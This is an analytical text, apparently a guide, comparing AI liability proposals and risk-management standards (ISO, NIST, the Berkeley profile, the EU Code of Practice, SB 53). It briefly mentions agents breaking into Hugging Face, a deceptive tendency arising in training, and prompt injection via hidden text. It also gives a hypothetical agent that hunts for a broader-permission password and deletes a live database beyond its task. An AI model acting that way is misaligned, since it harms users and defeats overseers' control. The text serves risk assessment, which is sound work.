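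Ordinary damages would still not deter the worst disasters, since a bankrupt company can't pay for them. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) in smaller cases where compensation is possible. Courts could award them even if nobody had acted maliciously or recklessly.

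Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a small accident that reveals the same weakness. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million. To make the developer face that cost in advance, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages for the small accident, because 1/100 of $1 billion is $10 million. But the court would need to know the chance of catastrophe, and if its estimate were ten times too high, the added damages would also be ten times too high.

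Renee Henson's article *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) argues for strict liability because AI's creators admit they don't know what their technology is capable of. That ignorance is a good reason for caution, but it isn't enough under the third Restatement, which requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk.

Keith Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. He suggests that a company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for all the harm caused by testing or using it, so a victim could recover full damages from either. He admits the case isn't a "slam-dunk", since courts have traditionally applied the doctrine of ultrahazardous activities to physical harm, not to stolen data or financial loss.

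Porcaro calls the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face a perfect example, but he also writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards. If so, the incident resembles the badly maintained tank car more than the balloon, and negligence law might handle it well. He argues more persuasively that strict liability would spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care means in cutting-edge research.

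The most detailed proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states by an organisation that campaigns on risks from AI. The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be abnormally dangerous. It would make developers strictly liable for harm above any of these thresholds:

- 100 deaths, or 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, from a single event or over twelve months
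- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage over twelve months

Under the bill, developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted on its own. The bill would exempt ordinary users and independent businesses that build on a model from its liability rules, although other laws would still apply to them. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or derived model.

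A legislature can make such a declaration without satisfying either Restatement. The bill's findings include a claim that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, but that claim is not evidence. In its July summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute also argues that the public can't trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care. That is a separate argument, because a danger that companies could prevent but don't isn't inherent. Strict liability might still be useful in that case, since victims often struggle to prove what happened inside a company.

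None of these proposals appears to be law. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now. In late July 2026, Porcaro still expected the first attempt to argue his position in court. Early lawsuits have mostly concerned chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide. One of them, against Character Technologies, survived a motion to dismiss in 2025, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026. California has adopted a narrower rule that prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but it doesn't make them liable without fault.

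### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability, with qualifications, mainly because strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm from a model while they receive only part of the benefit. He doesn't think that frontier AI is safe or that developers should escape responsibility.

For instance, a developer must decide how freely its model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it has reason to make the model refuse too often, and other users lose useful information. Weil proposes subsidising beneficial AI in response. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's reason to block that particular answer, and that a subsidy for each kind of useful answer would be almost impossible to run.

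Limiting strict liability to catastrophes avoids much of this problem, but not all of it under the Future of Life Institute's bill. Separate deaths over a year can add up to the bill's threshold of 100, so a widely used chatbot might cross it through many unrelated conversations. Ramakrishnan also considers limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities. He finds the boundary hard to draw, since a model that can find flaws in simple code differs only by degree from one that can attack a power grid.

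He also rejects Weil's claim that negligence law can't cover unpreventable behaviour. Courts can find that releasing a product was itself careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company violates its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A developer that couldn't make its model safe could likewise be negligent for releasing it.

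Whether frontier AI is inherently risky depends on which safeguards count as care. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public could count either as a precaution or as doing less of a dangerous activity. If declining to release a model counts as care, then care can eliminate nearly all the risk of release, but otherwise some risk will remain. Auditors' baselines also depend on which safeguards people decide to count.

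Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability may give a company worse incentives when a disaster would bankrupt it. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets choosing among three levels of safety spending, where a possible catastrophe would cost $200 billion. The two right-hand columns follow from his figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected total cost | Society's expected total cost |
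|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Bankruptcy weakens both strict liability and negligence as incentives for safety. Under strict liability the developer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so the basic measures are cheapest for it, even though society would be far better off with the comprehensive ones. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would help because better precautions might lead a jury to clear the developer. His numbers support this only for the advanced measures, which would cost the developer $50 million if they were certain to clear it, less than the $60 million for the basic ones. The comprehensive measures would cost $200 million even if they removed all liability, so a purely self-interested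 developer still wouldn't choose them.

Another critic, Kevin Frazier, argues that a patchwork of state liability rules would hold back innovation and disadvantage smaller developers, as Weil (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Liability*. Frazier also argues that norms for AI are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law. The concern about small developers applies less to the Future of Life Institute's bill, which covers only companies that have carried out extremely large training runs.

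Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove. Under his approach, if a chatbot actively encouraged a child to commit suicide, a jury could infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. He also warns that any liability rule can discourage developers from looking for risks, because a record of what they found might help someone sue them. He concludes that liability isn't enough and that AI urgently needs regulation that applies before harm occurs.

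### What nuclear liability would add

A nuclear accident could cause more damage than any plant operator could pay for. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes liability rules for frontier AI similar to the nuclear industry's, covering events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be liable even if it was not at fault. It would also be the only party liable, which lawyers call channelled or exclusive liability. After a nuclear accident, for example, victims can claim compensation from the plant's operator even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the leak.

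Trout would require the developer to carry insurance and would cap its liability. A company's assets already limit what it can pay, and he would set the cap well above that amount, so the cap shouldn't weaken the incentive to be careful. Without a cap, he argues, insurance for such large and uncertain risks would be too expensive to buy. He also envisages the government paying or reinsuring part of any loss that private insurers can't cover.

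In Ramakrishnan's example, compulsory insurance could change the developer's choice. If an insurer covered the whole $200 billion and charged a premium equal to the expected loss, the developer would face the costs in the last column and choose the comprehensive measures. The Future of Life Institute's bill also concentrates liability on developers, but it does not require insurance, so the bankruptcy problem remains. According to a Harvard (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil, his framework includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous abilities.

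Trout expects insurers to do more than pay claims. American nuclear insurers pool their resources and send specialist engineers to inspect plants. When warnings from the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, went unheeded, it once shared them with the utility's board and the government regulator. This led to the dismissal of two senior executives. Trout thinks AI insurers would similarly study how accidents could happen, monitor developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. He doesn't claim they could replace regulators.

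Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the insurance available to the industry, even though an accident could cause more damage than that. They also note that nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if security was inadequate, and suggest that AI companies should be responsible for downstream harm even when others misuse their systems. The nuclear precedent supports holding a developer liable if poor security lets thieves steal a dangerous model, but it gives less support to liability for misuse that good security couldn't have stopped.

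The insurance argument depends on whether insurers can tell safer developers from more dangerous ones. Trout accepts that insurers would have too few past catastrophes to set premiums from accident statistics, and expects them to rely on models of how accidents happen, as nuclear insurers do. But if an insurer charged a developer the same premium whether its safety measures were basic or comprehensive, the developer would again have no financial reason to pay for the better ones.

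## Choosing a standard and seeing what it requires

An insurer that wants to charge careful developers less needs a description of what careful developers do, and so does a regulator, a customer or a newly appointed head of risk. Several organisations have published such descriptions, but for different readers, and some are more binding than others.

Standards bodies distinguish guidance, which is recommended, from requirements, which an organisation must meet to claim that it follows the standard. Auditors can certify an organisation against requirements because these are definite enough to check. A code of practice is a set of commitments that companies can choose to sign, while a statute applies without their agreement.

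### The international standards

ISO 31000, the source of the steps described earlier, is guidance for organisations of any kind, and ISO doesn't intend it for certification. Analysts following it consider the existing controls and how well they work, but they don't have to estimate the risk without controls. After treating a risk, managers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and they document and monitor it. One way to treat a risk is to avoid it by not starting or continuing the activity that causes it, but ISO leaves the organisation to decide when to do that.

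Guide 51 is for a much smaller group, the committees that write product safety standards. A saw maker would normally follow the standard for saws and might never read the guide. The guide describes a loop in which the drafters identify the users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, look for hazards, and estimate the risk. If the risk isn't tolerable, they reduce it and estimate again. They therefore estimate risk both before and after safeguards, although the guide doesn't call the first estimate "inherent risk". The loop ends only when the residual risk is tolerable, so a product whose risk no measure could make tolerable would never complete it.

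Two newer standards are specifically about AI. Like ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) is guidance. It applies the older standard to organisations that develop, provide or use AI, keeping its structure and adding advice on objectives such as fairness, sources of risk such as poor training data, and the stages of an AI system's life.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) contains requirements that companies can be certified against. It covers an organisation's AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to run its AI work. The organisation must assess its AI risks, plan how to treat them, and assess how its systems could affect people and society. Management has to approve the plan and accept the residual risks. The standard doesn't require an estimate of risk before controls are applied, or set a level of risk at which work has to stop.

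A certificate is therefore evidence that a company has a process and follows it. The company could follow the process and still accept a large risk. The company also decides which activities the management system covers, so a customer should check that the certificate covers the product being sold.

### NIST's framework

The best-known American document is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. The framework is voluntary and is meant for organisations in any industry that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It lists outcomes for them to achieve, grouped under four functions.

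- Govern: the hospital assigns responsibilities, trains its staff, makes senior executives responsible for decisions about risk, and plans how to retire the chatbot safely. This function continues throughout the other three.
- Map: the hospital records the chatbot's purpose, its users and the setting in which they will use it. It also decides how much risk it will tolerate and records the likelihood and size of each possible impact. It can then make a first decision about whether to go ahead.
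- Measure: the hospital tests the chatbot in conditions similar to those it will work in. People who didn't build it take part in the assessment, and testing continues once patients are using it.
- Manage: the hospital decides whether to proceed, deals with the most serious risks first, documents what remains, and makes sure that someone can switch the chatbot off.

The framework doesn't call for separate estimates of risk with and without safeguards. Its Map function includes estimating the likelihood and size of each impact but doesn't specify which safeguards to assume are working, so two hospitals could record different figures for the same chatbot.

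NIST gives more attention to residual risk. Under the Measure function, an organisation must demonstrate that the residual risk is within its tolerance before it deploys a system. Under Manage, it documents the residual risks to end users and to other organisations that acquire the system. However, the framework defines the term in two ways. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, defines residual risk as the risk remaining after treatment, whereas the Manage function defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks".

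Some invented figures show why this could cause trouble. Suppose the chatbot's wrong answers would cost patients $100,000 a year, and a clerk's checks reduce this to $20,000. The hospital also expects leaks of personal data to cost patients $5,000 a year and decides to do nothing about them. The risk remaining after treatment is $25,000, but someone who takes "unmitigated" to mean "untreated" would count only the $5,000. The first definition is safer, since patients also bear the other $20,000.

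NIST writes that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely "can be counterproductive in practice", because organisations can't prevent every incident and may waste scarce resources trying. This is consistent with the claim that some risk always remains, but it is mainly advice about priorities. An organisation can't use it to show that any particular risk is small enough to leave alone.

NIST also says that if a system presents unacceptable levels of risk, development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". Its examples are cases where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or catastrophic risks are present. Including development matters because a company could otherwise keep training a dangerous model as long as it didn't release it.

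The advice is less strict than it sounds, because the framework is voluntary and NIST explicitly doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate. An organisation without a legal limit mostly decides for itself what is unacceptable. The phrase "catastrophic risks are present" is also ambiguous, since it might describe every model with some chance of contributing to a disaster or only those with a substantial chance. NIST concedes that its framework may not be readily applicable where people can't yet specify a tolerance for AI risk. That is a serious limitation for frontier AI, because people disagree widely about how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

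NIST is revising the framework and says the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directed it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. At least one part of version 1.0 would have to change, because the Govern function includes a category on workforce diversity. The plan also gave NIST other tasks, and the revision may go further. NIST's main web page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still offered version 1.0 for download in June 2026. A contract or company policy that cites the framework should name the version, or its meaning may change when NIST publishes the next one.

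NIST also writes profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular industry or technology. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out the concept for a profile on critical infrastructure, including the industrial control systems that run physical equipment. Because this is an early concept note, operators can't use the profile yet.

### Why general-purpose models need something more

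The hospital can follow NIST's framework because it knows what its chatbot is for. NIST calls the framework "use-case agnostic", meaning it suits any use, but whoever applies it still has to specify one. Under the Map function, they identify the application's intended purpose, specific tasks and scope. Under the Manage function, they determine whether the system achieves its purpose and make sure they can switch it off if its results are inconsistent with its intended use.

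The company that trained the chatbot's model would struggle to answer, because it can't list every use. NIST noted in 2023 that a developer often doesn't know how others may use its system, and that failures of large pre-trained models are harder to predict.

Organising standards around a known use made sense because the harm an error can do depends on the use. A wrong answer about a bill costs a patient money, but a wrong answer about a drug dose could be fatal, even if the same model gives both. Asking about the use directs attention to the more dangerous error. This is still the right place to start for organisations like the hospital, which put a model to a particular purpose, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context implies. But it leaves a gap for developers, who also have to look for dangers common to many uses and for misuse that no customer would write down as a purpose.

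NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a profile for generative AI, fills part of this gap. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile lists twelve risks that these systems create or make worse, including confident falsehoods, leaks of personal data, the use of the same few models everywhere, and help with chemical or biological weapons. It also suggests specific actions for many of the framework's outcomes, such as setting minimum thresholds for approving deployment and having a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. Another suggestion is that, before building a highly capable model, an organisation should plan how to test periodically for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.

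The profile recommends evaluating both a model's dangerous capabilities and the robustness of its safety measures. A developer would need both results to compare the risk before and after safeguards, although this recommendation doesn't call for that comparison. A capability score alone isn't an estimate of risk.

NIST limited the profile to risks that had empirical evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. This makes the list easier to defend, but it goes out of date quickly. For example, the profile reports that in recent studies, language models gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. Those studies tested models available by mid-2024. Less than two years later, Mythos Preview was finding software flaws that people had missed for decades, so a developer shouldn't assume that earlier reassuring results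 in other fields, such as biology, still hold.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding supplement to NIST's framework. Most of its authors worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and people often call it the Berkeley profile. It is voluntary guidance, mainly for developers of the largest and most advanced models, and it keeps NIST's four functions. It sets a group of steps as the minimum for anyone who uses it.

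One of these steps is to divide the work between developers and their customers. An organisation should take on the tasks for which it has much better information or ability than others in the supply chain. In the hospital example, the developer would test whether the model can help someone make a weapon, since the hospital has neither the expertise nor the access. The hospital would check how patients understand answers about their bills.

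Other minimum steps address the missing list of uses. The developer identifies reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, and considers whether the model could lead to catastrophic harm. Such harm could come from correlated failure, in which a single fault affects many organisations at once because they all rely on the same model. The developer also has people attack the model to find its weaknesses. If the developer identifies an important risk that it can't yet measure, it keeps the risk on the register and continues to track it.

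Barrett and colleagues want developers to review all these steps before each major investment in development or deployment. A company that waited until release would already have spent the money and be under more pressure to continue. They also call for thresholds that prevent unacceptable risk and quote NIST's advice about ceasing development. Their minimum steps don't include a separate estimate of the risk before safeguards. They left AI agents for future versions, so a developer of agents will need additional guidance.

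### The European Code of Practice

A code of practice for general-purpose AI accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission released it on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting and took comments from AI companies and civil society. The code has three chapters. According to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk".

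Systemic risk broadly means the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web page that reproduces the text, includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the chapter. They warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models and asked the Commission to narrow it. Otherwise, the developer of a fairly ordinary model could face duties designed for the most advanced ones.

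A company that signs the chapter has to write a framework for managing systemic risk and then apply it to each model. It must always consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The company also looks for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. For each one, it develops scenarios of how the model could lead to harm. These scenarios fill much of the role that intended use has in older standards. A scenario might follow a criminal group with little technical skill as it finds a flaw, writes the attack and shuts down a hospital. The company can then ask what the model contributes at each stage, even if no customer intended such a use.

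Next the company tests the model, works through the scenarios, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must complete this process before placing the model on the European market, and afterwards it must monitor the model and reassess it if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold.

Of the instruments written specifically for AI, the chapter comes closest to requiring estimates of risk both before and after safeguards. In the report it sends to the EU's AI Office before release, the company must compare the systemic risk with safeguards in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited". Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, for instance through better prompts, extra tools or further training. Testers must also have access to the version with the fewest safety measures, such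 as one that developers have not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

The comparison still has weaknesses. A company's estimate for a fully elicited model might still assume safeguards such as identity checks or staff who watch for suspicious use. The chapter also allows companies to express their estimates in words. If one company reported that its safeguards reduce a risk from "critical" to "moderate" and another reported a range of probabilities and damages, the AI Office would have trouble telling which model was more dangerous.

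The rule for stopping is clearer. A company may proceed with development, release or use only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, adding safeguards, and assessing the risk again. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves later or someone gets around the safeguards.

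The company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, but it has to justify them to the AI Office. For each of the four risks above, the criteria must include measurable levels based on what models can do, with at least one that the model hasn't reached. This requires the company to plan for a more capable successor, though it can still set the levels too high.

Outsiders may see much less than the AI Office does, because the company has to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk and can leave out sensitive commercial information. Oversight therefore depends largely on whether the office can examine the full reports. The experts who led the drafting supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and urged the Commission to change how it recruits technical staff. They also called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.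 They are not neutral judges, but none of the other AI documents described here combines a before-and-after comparison with such a definite rule for stopping.

### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Main users | Status | Estimate before safeguards | Residual risk | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Any organisation | Guidance | Not required | Decide whether it is acceptable | Avoiding the activity is one option |
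| Guide 51 | Committees that write safety standards | Guidance | Yes, before each round of reduction | Estimate again after each round | Continue reducing until the risk is tolerable |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Guidance | Not required | As in ISO 31000 | As in ISO 31000 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Certifiable | Not specified | Management must accept it | No set level |
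| NIST framework | Organisations that build or use AI | Voluntary | Not specified | Document it and keep it within tolerance | Cease at unacceptable levels |
| NIST generative AI profile | Organisations that build or use generative AI | Voluntary | Tests of capability, no separate risk estimate | As in the NIST framework | Have a plan to halt |
| Berkeley profile | Developers of the most advanced models | Voluntary | Not among the minimum steps | Builds on the NIST framework | Set thresholds and follow NIST's advice |
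| EU Safety and Security chapter | Providers of models with systemic risk | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | Yes, with the model fully elicited | Yes, with safeguards in place | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable |

None of these documents gives a number for acceptable risk, so two companies could follow the same document, estimate the same level of risk, and make opposite decisions about release.

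### Laws that require a framework

The code is voluntary, but since 2 August 2025 the EU AI Act has required providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. ALLAI describes the code as the default way to demonstrate compliance with these duties. A provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way. The Act covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, and it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

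California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, and reviews those safeguards before deployment. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

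SB 53 doesn't specify how much catastrophic risk is acceptable or require a company to stop at any particular level of risk. A developer with a weak framework could therefore comply with the law as long as it published the framework honestly and followed it. Publication still has some value, because outsiders can compare what companies promise and the state can penalise a company that breaks its own rules. The law also gives voluntary documents a role by requiring developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices into their frameworks.

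New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most critical incidents under SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 may also apply to developers that operate in that state.

Other American initiatives don't create such duties. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a government testing programme before deployment. It has no legal force unless Congress passes it, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill on liability has none in a state unless that state passes it. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House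 accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

A voluntary standard may still matter in court. Someone who sues for negligence can point to a published standard as evidence of what reasonable care involves. A company can do the same in its defence, but following common industry practice isn't always enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court led by Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable after the tugs lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, and the court decided that the owners should have supplied them, even though few tug owners did at the time.

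### Which document to use

An organisation that uses someone else's model for a known purpose can start with NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 23894, since it can answer their questions about users, setting and purpose. It may also want ISO/IEC 42001 if its customers ask for a certificate. It should ask the developer which residual risks it has documented, because the organisation probably can't find them all itself.

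A frontier developer should first find out which statutes apply to it. The EU chapter is the best starting point for its own process, even if the developer sells nothing in Europe, because the chapter begins with scenarios and requires a decision about whether to proceed. The Berkeley profile can also help the developer divide responsibilities with customers and decide when to carry out reviews. Whichever standard it chooses, the developer should list the safeguards that it left out of the first estimate and included in the second, since none of the documents defines that baseline precisely enough.

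A company that says it is "aligned with NIST" may have worked through every outcome in the framework or only a few, and nobody certifies the claim. Someone judging a developer from outside can learn more by asking which version of a standard it uses, which models and activities it applies the standard to, what criteria it sets for acceptable risk, and which person can stop a release. The company should also be able to describe a decision that the process changed, such as a delayed launch or a restricted feature.

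## Setting the scope and finding hazards when a tool has no fixed use

Whichever standard a company follows, it first has to decide what it is assessing. A machine's manufacturer starts its risk analysis from the intended use, according to *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a statement by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety in standards work. European machinery law then requires the manufacturer to consider foreseeable misuse and foreseeable abnormal situations, such as faults.

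The intended use is a good starting point because it narrows the search for hazards. Once a manufacturer has said its saw is for cutting wood, it can ask who will use the saw, where, and what could go wrong. ISO/IEC note that the same hazard can cause different problems for different users, and that people can control risks more closely in a workplace than at home. Their definition of foreseeable misuse covers the predictable behaviour of all users, including children and elderly people.

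Medical-device standards put some conduct in a separate category called abnormal use. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, gives examples that include sabotage, intentional disregard of safety information, and a hospital technician disabling the alarms on a respirator. An AI developer can't set deliberate abuse aside in this way, because misuse by criminals is one of the main reasons to assess a model.

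A general-purpose model also has no specific intended use to narrow the search for hazards, and its hazards depend on what people connect it to. For example, a model that can explain how to delete a database can delete one itself if it has access to a company's cloud account. Anyone who fine-tunes the model may also change its behaviour.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that a model might help with biological weapons by using knowledge it reads during a conversation rather than from its training. A developer that had removed dangerous biology from the training data would still have to consider what users might paste in. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

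### What to assess instead

When a tool has no intended use, assessors and lawmakers need another way to set the scope. They can base it on a model's capabilities, the setting where people use it, an organisation's role in the supply chain, or the company that develops it.

A developer can list an AI system's capabilities without knowing who will use it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called aspect-oriented hazard analysis. Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as sending email or spending money) and the parts of society it could affect, and ask at each point what harm could follow.

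Many developers search less widely for hazards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and on propensities, such as a tendency to undermine safeguards, and cover access and deployment less systematically. Capability tests also reveal little about harms such as discrimination, which a model can cause without unusual skill.

Lawmakers usually set thresholds by the number of operations used to train a model, which is easier to measure than its capability. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, reports that Grok 3 became the first model to exceed it in February 2025, and that the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Rules meant for a handful of models would then cover hundreds.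 They would also miss some capable models, because a developer can use a large model to train a smaller one that behaves much like it with a fraction of the computation.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that almost certainly fell below the training-compute threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It belonged to a new type of model that improves when it uses more computation to answer. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count the computation used for failed training runs and for generating synthetic training data.

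*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends using training compute as a first filter to bring models to regulators' attention, but calls it a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk. Limiting it to this role is sensible because a crude filter does less damage if it only triggers a closer look and regulators can correct its mistakes. The EU, for example, lets developers argue that a model above its threshold is less capable than the most advanced ones.

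A law could instead refer to dangerous capabilities directly. Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal centre write and update a definition based on such capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for them. Independent testing would weaken this objection, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to depend on developers' own investigations for the foreseeable future.

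Assessment by setting works well for the hospital with its chatbot, but it can cover far too much when applied as a general rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affects access to jobs, loans and other services. An algorithm that decides who sees a job advertisement arguably affects access to jobs, so a company might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media. Assessment by setting also comes too late for dangers that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive, because customers have little chance of detecting them.

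Rules can also apply to particular roles. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on model developers, whereas California's failed SB 1047 would also have covered suppliers of computing power and auditors. But roles are hard to separate. Google and Microsoft, for instance, both develop models and sell products that contain them, and a customer that fine-tunes a model does part of a developer's job.

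Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies, much as American law does with many banks and insurers. Their sample rule applies to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. They argue that some dangers come from a developer's conduct or from its models in combination, rather than from the features of any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. Two of its models might be more dangerous together than apart if, for example, a skilled agent could use a weaker model's knowledge of biological threats. Regulators also wouldn't have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because they could require regular reports on everything the company is training, storing or deploying.

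A developer might try to avoid such a rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that there are few firms to watch. They have no good answer to the more serious problem that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend far less.

This argument is persuasive as a way to decide whom the law should oversee at the frontier. It is less useful to a risk manager inside the company, who still has to examine particular models and products. A frontier developer can set the scope as the whole company, list the capabilities of all its models, including unreleased ones, and then examine the settings it knows about. A customer can start with its own setting.

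### Who can see which hazard

No organisation in the supply chain can see every hazard. Suppose a software firm builds an AI agent on a frontier developer's model, and an online retailer uses the agent to remove old test databases from the cloud account that also hosts its shop. The agent has write access, so it can change and delete data. It deletes the live production database, which holds customers' orders, although its task covered only test databases.

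| Organisation | What it can see | What it can't easily see | What it should pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model exceeds its instructions in tests, and what changed in each version | The retailer's databases and permissions | Test results, known weaknesses and notice of new versions |
| Software firm | The agent's tools, its approval screen and errors at other customers | How the developer trained the model, and which data the retailer can't afford to lose | The permissions the agent needs and its known failures, to the retailer; faults in the model, to the developer |
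| Retailer | Which databases are live, who approves deletions and whether the backups work | Weaknesses in the model and errors at other companies | Near misses and unplanned uses |

Information has to travel in both directions. If a new version of the model is more persistent after a command fails, the retailer needs to know, because the permissions it set for the old version may no longer be adequate. If the agent tries to open a database outside its task, the retailer may be the only one to notice. Ziosi and colleagues write that there is no standard way to list such dependencies or to divide responsibility where one company's product meets another's. There are proposals for an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components. Until a standard exists, the retailer can use its contract with the software firm to require the items in the table.

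### Hazards from competence and incompetence

Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish hazards that come from a system's competence, such as skill at finding software flaws, from those that come from its incompetence, such as giving a patient the wrong drug dose.

The retailer's agent could delete the live database because it misunderstands its task and chooses the wrong database. Or it might lack permission to delete a test database, search the account for a password with broader permissions, and use it to run a command that deletes far too much. A more capable model would probably make fewer simple mistakes, but it would also be better at finding passwords. An assessor who looked only for errors would miss this second danger, which may grow as the model improves.

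### Methods for finding hazards

Published catalogues are the easiest place to start. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) is a catalogue for general-purpose AI that developers can use as a checklist. It covers topics from training data to effects on society, including agents and attacks against models. The retailer's risk manager could read the section on attacks and ask whether an outsider could hide instructions in text that the agent reads.

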